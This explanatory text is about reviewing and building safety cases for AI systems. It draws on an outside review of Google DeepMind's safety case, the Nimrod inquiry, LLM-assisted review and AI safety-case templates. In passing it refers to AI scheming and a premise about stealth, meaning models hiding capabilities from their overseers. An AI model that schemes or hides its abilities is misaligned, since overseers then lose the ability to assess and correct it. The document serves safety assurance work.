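Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. The reviewers worked from published documents, so there may be a hazard analysis or system model they never saw. They recommend that developers say when they are withholding evidence, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

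The team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and each member first read the safety case alone to avoid copying the others' opinions. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can also be expected to produce a long list of objections, so a decision-maker should ask which objections would change the decision.

Reviewers who are independent of the developer may still favor a particular method. Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0, the framework the team used, and some of the team's objections concern departures from the related notation, such as unexplained links between evidence and claims. A missing explanation matters if nobody can supply one, but the developers can easily add one that is missing only from the diagram.

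### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Critics object that people who write safety cases have to argue for a conclusion their employer wants. This encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. The result may be a large document that satisfies an auditor without making the system safer.

The best-known evidence is Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review of the loss of a British Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. He also criticised the company that was supposed to check the safety case independently, so external review doesn't guarantee a sound safety case either.

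These problems are worse when the safety case is long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues report that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may have to extract the argument from this material before they can judge it. This can lead them to check its presentation instead of its reasoning, particularly because they usually know less about the system than its developers do.

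Supporters reply that people make the same mistakes without a safety case, and that those mistakes are then harder to see. The review of Google DeepMind's argument offers some evidence for this. Barrett and colleagues praised the safety case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses. They could point to the premise about stealth because Phuong and colleagues had written it down. If the company had published only test scores, the reviewers would have had to guess why it thought those scores showed safety.

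But this was one review of one document, with no comparison group. It shows that outsiders can find serious gaps in about four person-months, but it does not show that safety cases lead to better decisions or fewer accidents. The reviewers also warn that publishing criticism could discourage companies from sharing their safety cases.

The review suggests that expertise matters more than procedure. Team members raised many of the main concerns when they first read the document, and those with more experience of AI and safety found more of them. At the end, the team noticed that it had not followed up several early doubts, such as one about the assumption that a model either can or cannot scheme, with nothing in between. Reviewers should keep a list of their first concerns and check it again before they finish.

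AI could reduce the reading, but the available evidence is dated. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers. Most of the models reviewed fairly well, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. But they also invented problems or gave advice too general to be useful, so people still had to refine the results. Newer models may do better, but a developer who uses one should test it on safety cases with known flaws.

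Safety case authors can also work against their own bias. Barrett and colleagues suggest writing a *counter-case*, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough. For the robot, a counter-case could collect evidence for the claim "The detector will miss someone carrying a mattress". If the developers can't rebut it, they have found a hazard that the original safety case left open. The reviewers also recommend naming the company as the author, rather than individual employees, so that people find it easier to criticise the document.

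### What templates for AI add

A safety case template is a structure that developers fill in for their own system. Templates already exist for autonomous vehicles and other safety-critical systems. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional safety cases suit modern AI poorly because they rely on a stable design and known ways of failing. Developers of large AI models discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company may also build its product on another company's model, which can change without notice.

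Their templates sort claims, arguments and evidence into types. A claim might concern what a system can do or which limits it stays within. Evidence can come from sources such as formal methods, tests, expert judgment and records of use. The types can overlap, and they don't rank the evidence by strength. They give developers and reviewers a common vocabulary, which matters because two teams may mean very different things by "robustness claim".

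Lee and colleagues also provide four *patterns*, which are reusable pieces of argument for common problems:

| Problem | What a reviewer of the delivery robot could ask |
|---|---|
| Testing reveals new abilities or failures | Did the developers add the new failures to the hazard analysis? |
| There is no agreed right answer to compare with | Is the robot safer than the couriers it replaces, and is their accident rate acceptable? |
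| The model changes after approval | Which goals need new evidence after this update? |
| A decision depends on a threshold | Who chose the threshold, and did they choose it before the test? |

The second pattern needs particular care because, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers often compare an AI system with people or older software that nobody ever certified as safe. A claim that the system is "no worse than before" is then only about relative risk, and developers still have to explain in the safety case why that level of risk is acceptable.

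The third pattern is relevant to G3 because it makes developers plan for updates. They can use it, like the process by Abeywickrama and colleagues, to identify which claims to check again, but it does not supply the new evidence.

The patterns by Yu and colleagues for the driving model SimLingo are narrower. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. A developer needs both, because a car that ignored all its passengers' instructions would satisfy the first.

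Yu and colleagues' procedure for filling in the patterns also shows how a template can reinforce confirmation bias. They expect the goals to reveal what is still missing, but the procedure only involves searching the system's documents for suitable evidence to attach to each goal at the bottom of the diagram. It has no step for finding evidence against a goal. Developers could add one by requiring, next to each circle of evidence, the most serious known objection and the result of trying to confirm it. GSN's *dialectic extension* already has symbols for such challenges.

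Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. The example shows how a team could use the templates for a real decision, but not whether teams that write a safety case with the templates find more hazards than teams that write one without them. To test this, researchers could plant hazards in a system, give it to two groups, let only one group use the templates, and count how many of the hazards each group finds.
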